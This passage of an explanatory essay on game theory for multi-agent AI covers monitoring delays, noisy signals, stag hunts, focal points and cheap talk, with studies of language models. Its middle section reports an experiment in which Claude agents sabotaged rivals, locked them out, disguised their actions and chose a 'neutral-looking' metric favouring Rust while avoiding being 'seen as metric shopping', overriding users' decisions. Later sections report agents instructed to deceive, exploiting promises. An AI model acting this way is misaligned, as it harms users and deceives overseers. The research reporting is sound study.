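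Detection must be fast as well as accurate. Suppose the alarm catches every defection, but punishment starts only *d* rounds after the first offence. An agent that has already defected might as well continue until the alarm sounds. It gains 2 in each of the first *d* rounds and loses 2 in each round after that, so cooperation requires δ^*d* to be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperation survives a delay of three rounds (0.8³ is 0.512) but not four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). A weekly audit might therefore deter an agent that acts once a day much less than the audit's perfect accuracy suggests.

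### False alarms and punishment without cheating

Monitoring is perfect if every agent learns exactly what the others did. It is public but noisy if all the agents see the same, sometimes misleading, signal. It is private if each agent sees only its own signal. The alarm in the last example was public, and its only fault was that it sometimes failed to sound. Real signals also produce false alarms, which change how cooperation looks even when every agent is honest.

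The classic analysis is Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which begins with cartels that have nearly perfect monitoring. If firms take turns winning publicly announced contracts, for example, everyone can see when a firm bids low out of turn. No firm does, so an observer never sees a punishment.

Green and Porter consider a cartel whose members make identical products and restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the other firms produce. The price depends on total output and on swings in demand that no firm can observe directly. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, every firm switches for a fixed period to the output it would choose in one-shot competition, then goes back to restricting output.

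A firm that overproduces earns more now but raises the chance that the price will fall below the trigger. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more exactly offsets the extra risk of a price war, so no firm departs from its agreed output. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger, and the firms then all start a price war even though each can work out that demand is the cause.

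This is rational for two reasons. Once the other firms have switched to competitive output, each firm does best by switching too. And if the firms forgave a low price whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, they would always forgive it, so overproducing would go unpunished.

The same thing can happen with the shared database. Suppose the alarm sounds in 60% of the rounds in which one agent defects and in 5% of those in which both cooperate. After an alarm, both agents defect for a fixed number of rounds and then start over. Defecting raises the chance of an alarm by 55 percentage points. At δ = 0.8, an alarm must therefore reduce an agent's future payoff by at least 2/(0.8 × 0.55), or about 4.5, to offset the gain of 2. With the risk of further false alarms included, three rounds of punishment reduce it by about 4.4, which is slightly too little, and four rounds reduce it by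 about 5.3.

With four rounds of punishment, each agent's expected total is about 13.9. It would be 15 if the signal were perfect, 13.3 if the first alarm ended cooperation for good, and 5 if the agents never cooperated. In a long run of play, a false alarm would occur about once every 20 cooperative rounds, so the agents would spend one round in six punishing each other even though neither had cheated.

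Noise can also limit how much cooperation is worth attempting. Green and Porter note that a cartel may do best to give up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer or shorter price wars. Because the price does not show which firm overproduced, the firms can punish overproduction only by punishing everyone, including themselves.

Green and Porter argue that recurrent price wars hold a cartel together in their model, whereas economists had often taken such wars as a sign that firms were trying to form a cartel and failing. An overseer who finds bursts of defection in the logs of several AI agents could also misread them, because the bursts prove neither that an agent broke an arrangement nor that the arrangement has collapsed. Clarke (1983) describes a version of this problem that the agents themselves face. When firms are unsure of market conditions, what looks like cheating may be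 only an unusual observation. This confusion benefits customers if the cooperation is collusion.

### When agents see different evidence

Players who cannot see each other's actions may still share evidence about them. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe Green and Porter's setting as one where quantities are private but the price is public. Firms in that setting need the price to keep track of whether they are currently cooperating or punishing. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's own study, prices are private and everyone can see the quantities.

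Suppose instead that each database agent has its own alarm, which the other cannot hear. One night both agents limit their queries, but the first agent's alarm sounds by mistake. If the first agent defects as punishment and its partner's alarm detects this, the partner will conclude that the first agent started the trouble, because the partner's own alarm had been silent until then. Each agent can then believe that its own defections are punishment and the other's are aggression.

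If each alarm has an independent 5% chance of sounding when both agents cooperate, at least one sounds in 9.75% of those rounds, but both sound in only 0.25%. The agents would therefore disagree about whether anything had happened in about 97% of the rounds with a false alarm.

Private evidence also weakens an agent's reason to punish. After a public alarm, each agent expects the other to defect, so defecting is its best reply. After a private alarm, an agent that believes its partner is honest should conclude that the alarm was false and expect the partner to keep cooperating, so punishing would start a needless conflict. But if both agents ignore their alarms for this reason, either can defect without being punished. To deter defection, an agent must be willing to punish on evidence it thinks is probably wrong, without knowing whether its partner has seen anything similar.

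A shared log that both agents trust avoids much of this trouble, even if it is no more accurate than their separate alarms. The agents may still punish each other by mistake, but they will start and stop doing so at the same time.

### Three agents and one backend

Agents can also see the effects of an action without knowing who took it or why. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment of this kind. In each episode, the researchers told three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to migrate the same backend (the server side of an application) from Python to another programming language. One agent had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. The backend ran on a fourth machine, and at the start no agent knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched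 each episode for four hours.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were impeding its work on purpose. The agents protected their own changes and sabotaged their rivals', becoming more aggressive as the episode went on. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the system and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

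With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Truces did not simply become more common as models got stronger. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share, after Mythos 5, according to a LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

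The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, not how the agents behaved before that. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force, then undid this and agreed to a truce. A lockout that the agents later reversed thus counts as a truce, though on a live system it could have done damage before they reversed it.

A truce did not always serve the users who had assigned the tasks, either. In many cases the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, they held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up the migrations their users had asked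 for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. At most one user could have got the language they wanted, but an agent that stopped and reported the conflict would have let the users decide which.

### Hidden actions or incompatible goals

The experiment combined two possible causes of conflict. The agents did not know about one another, and their tasks could not all succeed.

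The agents' actions were only partly hidden from one another. An agent could see that something had replaced its work or stopped its program, and it could investigate, but at first it could not see why this had happened. A colleague with different instructions would have left much the same traces as a deliberate saboteur, so the two cases belonged to one information set, and the agent had to respond to both in the same way. It responded as if to a saboteur. Its retaliation then gave the other agents genuine evidence of hostility, much as a private false alarm can start a real conflict.

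Some of Anthropic's observations suggest that this misunderstanding mattered. In episodes where agents managed to communicate their goals, they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, and then stopped escalating. But this does not show that the knowledge caused the restraint, because a model more inclined to look for an innocent explanation may also be more inclined to compromise.

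Knowing about the others was not always enough either. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out its rivals, even though it noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It thought the alternative might be an endless struggle that left the system unusable.

Incompatible goals would have caused trouble even if each agent could see everything the others did. An agent that only wants the backend to run in its own language gains by excluding the others, however well it understands them. If the agents also want to do what the users would approve of, all three share an interest in stopping to ask. The instructions did not specify which of these goals an agent should have. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), emphasises the role of goals. He describes the agents' goals as only slightly different and suspects that overeager agents could turn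 small mistakes in their instructions into conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. He thinks training agents to give way more readily is not a complete answer, because agents that defer too easily to a group are more likely to collude.

Separating the two causes would take four versions of the experiment, because the agents could know about one another or not, and their tasks could be compatible or not. The tasks would be compatible if, for example, each agent migrated a different part of the backend to the same language. If unaware agents still resorted to sabotage in that case, conflicting goals could not be the cause. If agents with incompatible tasks knew about one another from the start and still fought over the language, hidden information could not be the whole explanation. Anthropic reports only the version with unaware agents and incompatible tasks, which shows that the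 combination can produce serious conflict but not how much each cause contributes.

The hidden information and the incompatible tasks don't explain the differences between models, since the researchers put all of them in the same situation. Almost every episode with Mythos 5 ended in a truce despite these conditions, so a model's own tendencies evidently matter a great deal.

The results also provide little evidence of how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not describe the case. According to the commentary on the truces, the researchers deliberately assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator access, two conditions that probably rarely occur together in normal use. It adds that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before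 work began. That would have removed the incompatible goals without making any agent's actions more visible. Withholding administrator access would have left the goals and what the agents could see unchanged, but made it much harder for them to lock one another out.

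## Uncertainty about what others will do

The agents that fought over the backend had incompatible tasks, but agents that agree on the best outcome can also fail to reach it. In the stag hunt described earlier, an agent that runs the safety check gets 4 if its partner runs it too and 0 if not. An agent that skips the check always gets 3, so doubt about its partner can be enough to make an agent skip it.

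### How confident an agent has to be

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will run the check with probability *p*. Running the check is then worth 4*p* on average and skipping it is worth 3, so running it is better only if *p* is above 3/4. An agent that is 70% confident its partner will run the check should therefore skip it, even though it expects the partner to cooperate. If both agents are 70% confident, both skip, and each then has evidence that its doubt was justified.

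In a larger group, each agent needs more confidence in each of the others. Suppose each transaction passes through *n* agents, and the check catches errors only if all of them run it. Running it is worth 4 times the probability that all *n* − 1 others run it. If the agents choose independently and each runs the check with probability *p*, that probability is *p*^(*n*−1), so *p* must be above 0.75^(1/(*n*−1)) for running the check to be the better choice.

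| Number of agents | How likely each must be to run the check | Chance that all the others run it if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 87% | 81% |
| 5 | 93% | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.003% |

In a group of ten agents that are each 90% reliable, running the check is worth about 1.5, half as much as skipping it. Two changes to the design would help without making any agent more reliable. If the check still worked with two of the ten agents missing, each agent would need to be only about 80% likely to run it. If the other nine agents always made the same choice as each other, an agent would need only 75% confidence that they would run the check.

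### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Both agents running the check is an equilibrium, and so is both skipping it, so an agent can't use equilibrium alone to predict what the other will do. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory that uses two criteria to choose between equilibria.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every agent does better in it than in any other equilibrium. Here, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one in which every agent runs the check, and each gets 4 instead of 3.

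Risk dominance depends on how much an agent loses by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium. In a two-player game, the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant. If both agents run the check, an agent that switches to skipping loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. If both skip it, an agent that switches to running it loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Skipping is therefore risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, a quicker test is to compare the average payoffs for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to run or skip the check. Running it gives 2 on average, and skipping it gives 3. If skipping gave less than 2, running the check would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

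Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so their theory recommends running the check. According to van Damme and Carlsson's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), they knew this ranking was hard to justify. The usual defence is that the agents would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, and since both know this, they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this almost amounts to assuming that the agents reason as a group. In their example, a bet pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people gain if both accept, but anyone less than 90% sure that the stranger will accept should refuse.

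Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which only half of the subjects chose the option that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

### How slight private uncertainty can decide the outcome

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave risk dominance a firmer basis. In a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in such games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

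For simplicity, suppose the only uncertain payoff is the value of skipping the check, *x*, which depends on how much business faster service would bring in. Each agent estimates *x* from its own data, with a small error independent of the other's. Before looking at the data, each agent considers every value in a wide range, from below 0 to above 4, equally likely.

1. An agent whose estimate is above 4 skips the check whatever it expects of its partner, because running the check never pays more than 4.
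2. An agent whose estimate is exactly 4 knows that its partner's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. If it is higher, the partner skips. The partner therefore runs the check with a probability of at most 1/2, which makes running it worth at most 2. Skipping is clearly better, and it is still better if the agent's estimate is slightly below 4.
3. Both agents can work this out, so the cutoff above which they are certain to skip moves down a little. An agent at the new cutoff again thinks its partner at most 50% likely to run the check. The cutoff keeps moving down until skipping is itself worth only 2.
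4. The same reasoning works from the other end. An agent whose estimate is below 0 is certain to run the check, and the cutoff for running it moves up until it also reaches 2.

The agents therefore skip the check if they estimate that *x* is above 2 and run it if they estimate that *x* is below 2. Risk dominance also switches at 2. If *x* is 3, they skip the check.

More accurate estimates do not help. Suppose every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth and an agent's estimate is 3. Both agents then know that they would gain by running the check together. But as far as the agent knows, its partner's estimate could be 3.02, and a partner with that estimate would think the agent's could be 3.04. Fifty such steps lead to an estimate of 4, at which an agent is certain to skip the check. Both agents know the relevant facts, but these facts are not common knowledge, which would require each agent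 to know that the other knows them, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

With *n* agents that must all run the check, an agent at the cutoff is equally likely to have the lowest estimate, the highest or any in between. The chance that all the others have lower estimates is 1/*n*, so the cutoff is 4/*n*. Ten agents would skip the check whenever skipping was worth more than 0.4, even though each would get 4 if they all ran it. Van Damme and Carlsson note that with more than two players, this cutoff generally differs from the one implied by risk dominance. For ten agents, the risk-dominance cutoff is about 0.7 under Harsanyi and Selten's definition. Under both methods, the agents skip the check when skipping is worth 3.

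The result depends on what the agents are uncertain about. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider a group in which each member has a small, independent chance of being privately tempted to defect. In that case, ten agents can still run the check in equilibrium, except when tempted, as long as each agent's chance of being tempted is at most about 3%.

Shared information can also change the outcome. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if the agents' shared information is precise enough relative to their private estimates, the cutoff can fall anywhere, depending on what the shared information indicates. A trusted public estimate of *x* could therefore help the two firms more than better private data would.

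It is also uncertain whether real agents reason this way. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models in stag hunts, cautions that these theories don't show that the models' beliefs develop as described.

### How groups of people settled on the worst equilibrium

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a larger version of the stag hunt on students. In each round, every member of a group chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each member therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another member chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone earns the most when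 all choose 7.

The large groups had 14 to 16 members. Some later played without any cost of effort, then with the cost restored, and finally in pairs (in one case, a group of three). The figures below come from Crawford (1991), *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*.

| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Large group, effort costly | Choices varied widely at first, but 72% of members reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
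| Large group, effort free | 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% reached it by the fifth |
| Large group, effort costly again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs that stayed together | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | Choices drifted with no clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, since they chose 7 as soon as effort was free. The cost of effort mattered because it made a high choice risky. With only 7 and 1 as options, a student in a pair would do better to choose 7 if their partner was more than 50% likely to choose it. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would have to be more than 95% likely to choose it.

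Repetition then made matters worse. Choices varied in the first round, so the lowest was well below 7, and those who had made the most effort earned the least. They cut back, and nobody could reverse the decline alone, because one person's extra effort doesn't raise the group's minimum. Crawford reports that announcing everyone's choices, instead of only the lowest, seems to have made little difference.

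As in the repeated stag hunt, a member of a fixed pair could teach their partner to cooperate by choosing 7 for a round or two and accepting a lower payoff. In changing pairs, the next partner would not have seen those choices, and someone else would benefit from them.

Caution alone can't explain the decline in these experiments, because the students who had fallen to effort 1 in large groups rose to 7 in fixed pairs. Caution may still have contributed. Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may keep getting a bad result in a stag hunt because its members are so averse to risk that they choose the safe option in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones.

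In later experiments by the same researchers, members of nine-person groups were paid according to the group's median effort and how close their own effort came to it, so a single low choice could no longer drag down the whole group. According to Crawford, the groups nearly always converged within ten rounds on the first round's median. They thus got stuck at an accidental starting point, even when everyone would have preferred a higher one.

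### Focal points

The calculations so far consider only each option's payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people also coordinate using features that don't affect the payoffs. A focal point is an option that stands out, and that each person expects to stand out to the others. Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, although any other place would have worked just as well.

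Focal points can help AI agents in the same way. Suppose two agents must save their halves of a report in the same folder and can't communicate. If the folders are called "shared", "k7" and "k8", both will probably choose "shared".

Suppose two agents must connect to a server in the same hour, and each chooses midnight because it stands out on any clock. If both clocks show universal time, they succeed. If one clock shows London time and the other shows Tokyo time, the agents connect eight or nine hours apart, because their clocks label different hours as midnight.

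Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, formalise this problem by giving each player a function that scores how much each equilibrium stands out. If the players share the same function and break ties in the same way, one equilibrium is focal for both. If a different equilibrium scores highest for each player, there may be no common focal point, however carefully they reason.

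Even a focal point that everyone recognises may not be enough for coordination. The large groups abandoned effort 7, although it was the highest number and the best outcome for everyone. Salience works best when the options are equally good and equally safe, as with the folders. When the option that stands out is risky, each agent must also be confident that the others will take the risk.

Agents that can't communicate can also coordinate by observing the same thing. In simulations from *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026), each agent could observe only one actor at a time. In a hunting task, agents that all watched the prey could infer from its reactions where their team-mates were. They succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 13% for agents that observed different things and predicted the rest. However, the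 prey followed fixed rules. An actor that learned to deceive the team might give every member the same false belief.

### Language models in these games

In small stag hunts, recent models often do well. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 13 models with a copy of itself for a single round without communication, and told each copy that its partner was the same model. A score of 0 meant the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 meant the best joint outcome. In the stag hunt, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

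Results were much weaker with four to six agents in two teams. Most models scored below 0 in the team coordination game. The team game closest to a large stag hunt rewards both teams only if enough members of each take a certain action. All the models beat its equilibrium score when they had two actions to choose from, but most of this advantage disappeared with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results may not apply to stronger systems.

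A larger group coordinated better in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026). Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played 20 rounds of a stag hunt that succeeded only if all ten joined in. An agent that hunted stag received 20 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while an agent that hunted hare received 12. If the agents chose independently, each would have to be more than 94% likely to hunt stag for the hunt to be worth joining. Ilami and Heydari describe the group's coordination as near-optimal even when the agents saw only how many others had chosen hare.

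The result looks slightly less impressive when measured by payoffs. With later rounds discounted, the agents earned about 81% of the maximum, compared with the 60% they would have earned by always hunting hare. Every agent also read in its prompt that the whole group would earn "far more" by coordinating on stag, a shared hint that the students never had. Still, the group did not settle into the bad equilibrium as the large groups of students did.

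Language models also seem to avoid that decline in minimum-effort games. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they consistently choose values that lead to efficient results and score much higher than people. The paper explains that models probably vary less in their choices. Less variation would help a great deal in a game that one low choice can spoil, even if no model had any expectation about what the others would do.

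*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a ten-player version in which each unit of effort subtracts half as much from a player's payoff as each unit of the group's minimum effort adds, the same ratio as in the student experiments. Its instructions warn the agents that anyone who makes more effort than the lowest member will lose out. As its title indicates, the study links how models play such games to how well they later work as a team.

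When groups receive only limited feedback on their joint result, language models overreact and keep switching their choices, according to *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), which compares them with groups of people. The models also adapt less than people do from one game to the next.

In focal-point games, models often coordinate as well as people or better. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as a partner. Copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. Pairs of different models fell in between.

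Results were more mixed on the questions that Aharon and colleagues took from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Where culture made an answer stand out to people, the models tended to choose an option that was central in some way. Prompting them to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above, while prompting them to choose the most salient answer had little effect.

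### Predicting a partner or favouring an option

Models can score well in these games without predicting what their partners will do. Two models that would each say "London" when asked to name a city will match even if neither takes the other into account. The experiments suggest that models take some account of their partners, but that much of their success comes from shared preferences.

Ballestero and colleagues separated these explanations by also asking the models to answer without any reward for matching. The models agreed less often without the reward, so they did change their answers to coordinate. But pairs that agreed more often without the reward also agreed more often with it. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or a person, noticeably changed what it wrote about the partner in its reasoning but had little effect on how often the two agreed.

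The results of Aharon and colleagues are consistent with this. Models' advantage over people was clearest when they were simply picking an answer and shrank when both were trying to coordinate. More reasoning did not help. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so another agent might well have seen a different option first.

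In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs inside the models. They trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read a model's internal activity and estimate hidden facts about a game, such as how often an opponent with a fixed strategy chose each action. The probes' estimates were usually more accurate than the models' own answers when asked directly. But the models used this information poorly, partly because they favoured particular action letters regardless of the payoffs. Choosing the best action given the probes' estimates would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. Stating the estimates in the prompt did not consistently improve their play.

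These tests used open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The probes show only that the information is present in a model, not that the model relies on it. An older case suggests that prompting can sometimes get a model to use such information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a repeated game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, but it coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

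Accurate beliefs about the other player matter more for cooperation than for playing safe. In the repeated games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model correctly identified a randomly choosing opponent only 26% of the time but made the best move 87% of the time, because constant defection was both the best reply and the safe one. Against a tit-for-tat player, the best reply was to cooperate. The model misidentified this opponent in almost half of the rounds, and learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly.

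## Limited and unreliable communication

An agent that doubts its partner could ask what the partner intends to do. In the booking example, the haulage firm's agent could warn the warehouse's agent that it will deploy its update at 9:00. This can fail in four ways. The agents may have no channel for messages, or they may have one that sometimes loses messages. The warehouse's agent may read the warning only after deploying its own update. Or it may read the warning in time but not believe it, because nothing stops the haulage agent from doing something else at 9:00.

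Different limits on communication need different remedies. Even a sincere promise is useless if the other agent reads it too late. A faster channel can fix that delay, but it does not make promises more believable. Agents without any channel have to rely on focal points and other shared cues.

### When a promise is believable

Even when the channel works perfectly, messages may not be binding. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that non-binding messages can be useful even though speakers can lie, but that they do not always lead players to a good equilibrium. Sending a message does not directly change payoffs, but it affects them if the listener acts on it, so a speaker that misleads its listener may hurt itself.

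Farrell and Rabin consider an announced plan highly credible if it is both self-committing and self-signalling. A plan is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

| Game | Announcement | If the listener believes it, does the speaker gain by keeping its word? | Would a speaker that planned the opposite gain if the announcement worked? |
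|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-coordination | "I will use server A" | Yes | No, the jobs would collide |
| Stag hunt | "I will run the check" | Yes | No, it gets 3 either way |
| Chicken | "I will deploy" | Yes | Yes, it gets 3 instead of 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No | Yes, it gets 5 instead of 1 |

In the server game, a single message solves the problem. Farrell and Rabin add that talking can lead to a better outcome than relying on a focal point, which may not suit the occasion. In their example, two people want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. The station restaurant is the obvious place to meet, but if one person names a good restaurant, both get a better dinner.

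In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. But Farrell and Rabin note that people often act as if they valued mutual cooperation for its own sake. For such people the game is a stag hunt, in which talk can help.

A further problem in chicken is that both agents want to make the same announcement. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar case in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If each announces their own favourite, neither message helps them coordinate. Farrell and Rabin also cite an experiment on a related game in which players coordinated much better when only one of them could speak. In chicken, messages can even make crashes more common.

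An agent can also ignore every message. The speaker then has no reason to prefer a meaningful message to noise, and if it sends noise, the listener is right to ignore it. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists in cheap-talk games. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

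Agents that invent their own signals have no established meanings to rely on. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, simulated simple agents that had to develop a vocabulary. A sender saw the state of its environment and sent a signal, a receiver chose an action, and both got the same reward, but the sender never saw the action. The agents always learned to coordinate. In some cases, however, the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action than the receiver did. Such agents then failed to coordinate with new partners. These misunderstandings did not arise in groups of at least three agents that all interacted with one another.

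### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt passes both tests only because an agent that skips the check gets 3 whatever its partner does. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in other stag hunts an agent gains when its partner trusts it, whatever it intends to do. In Farrell and Rabin's account of his example, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because nobody else is catching rabbits.

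A hunter who intends to catch rabbits therefore still wants the other to hunt the stag, and will promise to hunt it too. Aumann concludes that the promise reveals nothing about what a hunter will do, since those who intend to hunt the stag and those who intend to catch rabbits would both make it. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Aumann's objection would apply to the safety check if an agent that skipped it got a payoff of 3.5 when its partner ran it, perhaps because customers moved to the faster firm.

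Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each volunteer played ten rounds, with a different opponent in each. Some played a stag hunt in which the safe choice had a fixed payoff, and others played the version with Aumann's payoffs. In half the sessions, both players announced their intended choices before choosing.

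| Result | Fixed safe payoff | Aumann's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risky choice, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risky choice, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players chose differently, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| Players chose differently, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Players kept their word after both announced the risky choice | Over 96% | Under 50% |

Aumann was largely right about his game, although messages helped slightly. They also made mismatches more common in his game, because some players trusted an announcement that the other player did not honour. Without messages, people played the two games almost identically. Testing agents without messages could therefore miss a payoff difference that determines whether they keep their promises.

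Clark and colleagues also cite earlier work on the game with a fixed safe payoff, in which announcements by one player helped much less than announcements by both. Each player in a stag hunt needs reassurance about the other, whereas when two people want to attend different events, an announcement by one of them is enough to settle which event they choose.

### Promises between agents that meet again

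Agents that meet repeatedly can compare what others promise with what they do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment in which people played three simple games. Some received messages from their opponents, some saw what their opponents had done in the previous round, and some got neither. Messages and observation each led to more cooperation and higher payoffs, and which helped more depended on the game.

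Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave language models both. Pairs of agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one described earlier. The agents did not know the number of rounds, but were told that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, well above the 50% that grim strategies need when there are no accidents. However, the software reversed each agent's chosen action 10% of the time, so an agent that saw a defection could not tell whether its partner had intended it. In some games, each agent could also send one sentence per round, which its partner read before the next choice.

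Each agent had a hidden instruction. Neutral agents were told only to maximize their payoffs, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead their partners for their own gain.

After a defection in one game without messages, one of two neutral agents returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected for two rounds. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate in future, and both cooperated in the next round.

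Across all the games, messages raised neutral agents' probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. Even with messages, neutral agents usually did not return to cooperation in the next round. Neutral agents broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, so other agents had good reason to trust those promises.

Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises. In the two-player game, this gained them little in the long run because their partners stopped cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also calculated which types would spread if agents with higher payoffs became more common. The deceptive type could sometimes persist when agents couldn't send messages, but it died out when they could.

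Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player public goods game. In each round, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. At least two agents had to clean each round to keep up with the waste. The figures below are average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| Group | Deceiver, silent | Deceiver, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
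|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often than they had without communication, and the deceiver collected most of the benefit. A victim in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with the partner that cheated it, but in the public goods game the others could not stop cleaning without letting the waste build up for themselves too.

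The groups' total payoffs rose slightly, from 10.18 to 11.27 with benevolent agents and from 10.01 to 11.50 with neutral ones, so the channel would look like an improvement if judged by the total alone. But in mixed groups of benevolent and neutral agents, messages lowered the total because the agents coordinated on too much cleaning and left apples unpicked.

A simple classifier given the text of the deceivers' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling whether their promises in the prisoner's dilemma were sincere, whereas one trained on the model's internal activity separated sincere from insincere promises perfectly. However, only 25 of the deceivers' 1,261 promises to cooperate were sincere, so the second result rests on few sincere examples. The deceivers also lied because they were instructed to, so the experiment shows what a communication channel lets a deceptive agent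 do but doesn't measure how often ordinary agents deceive.

### The electronic mail game

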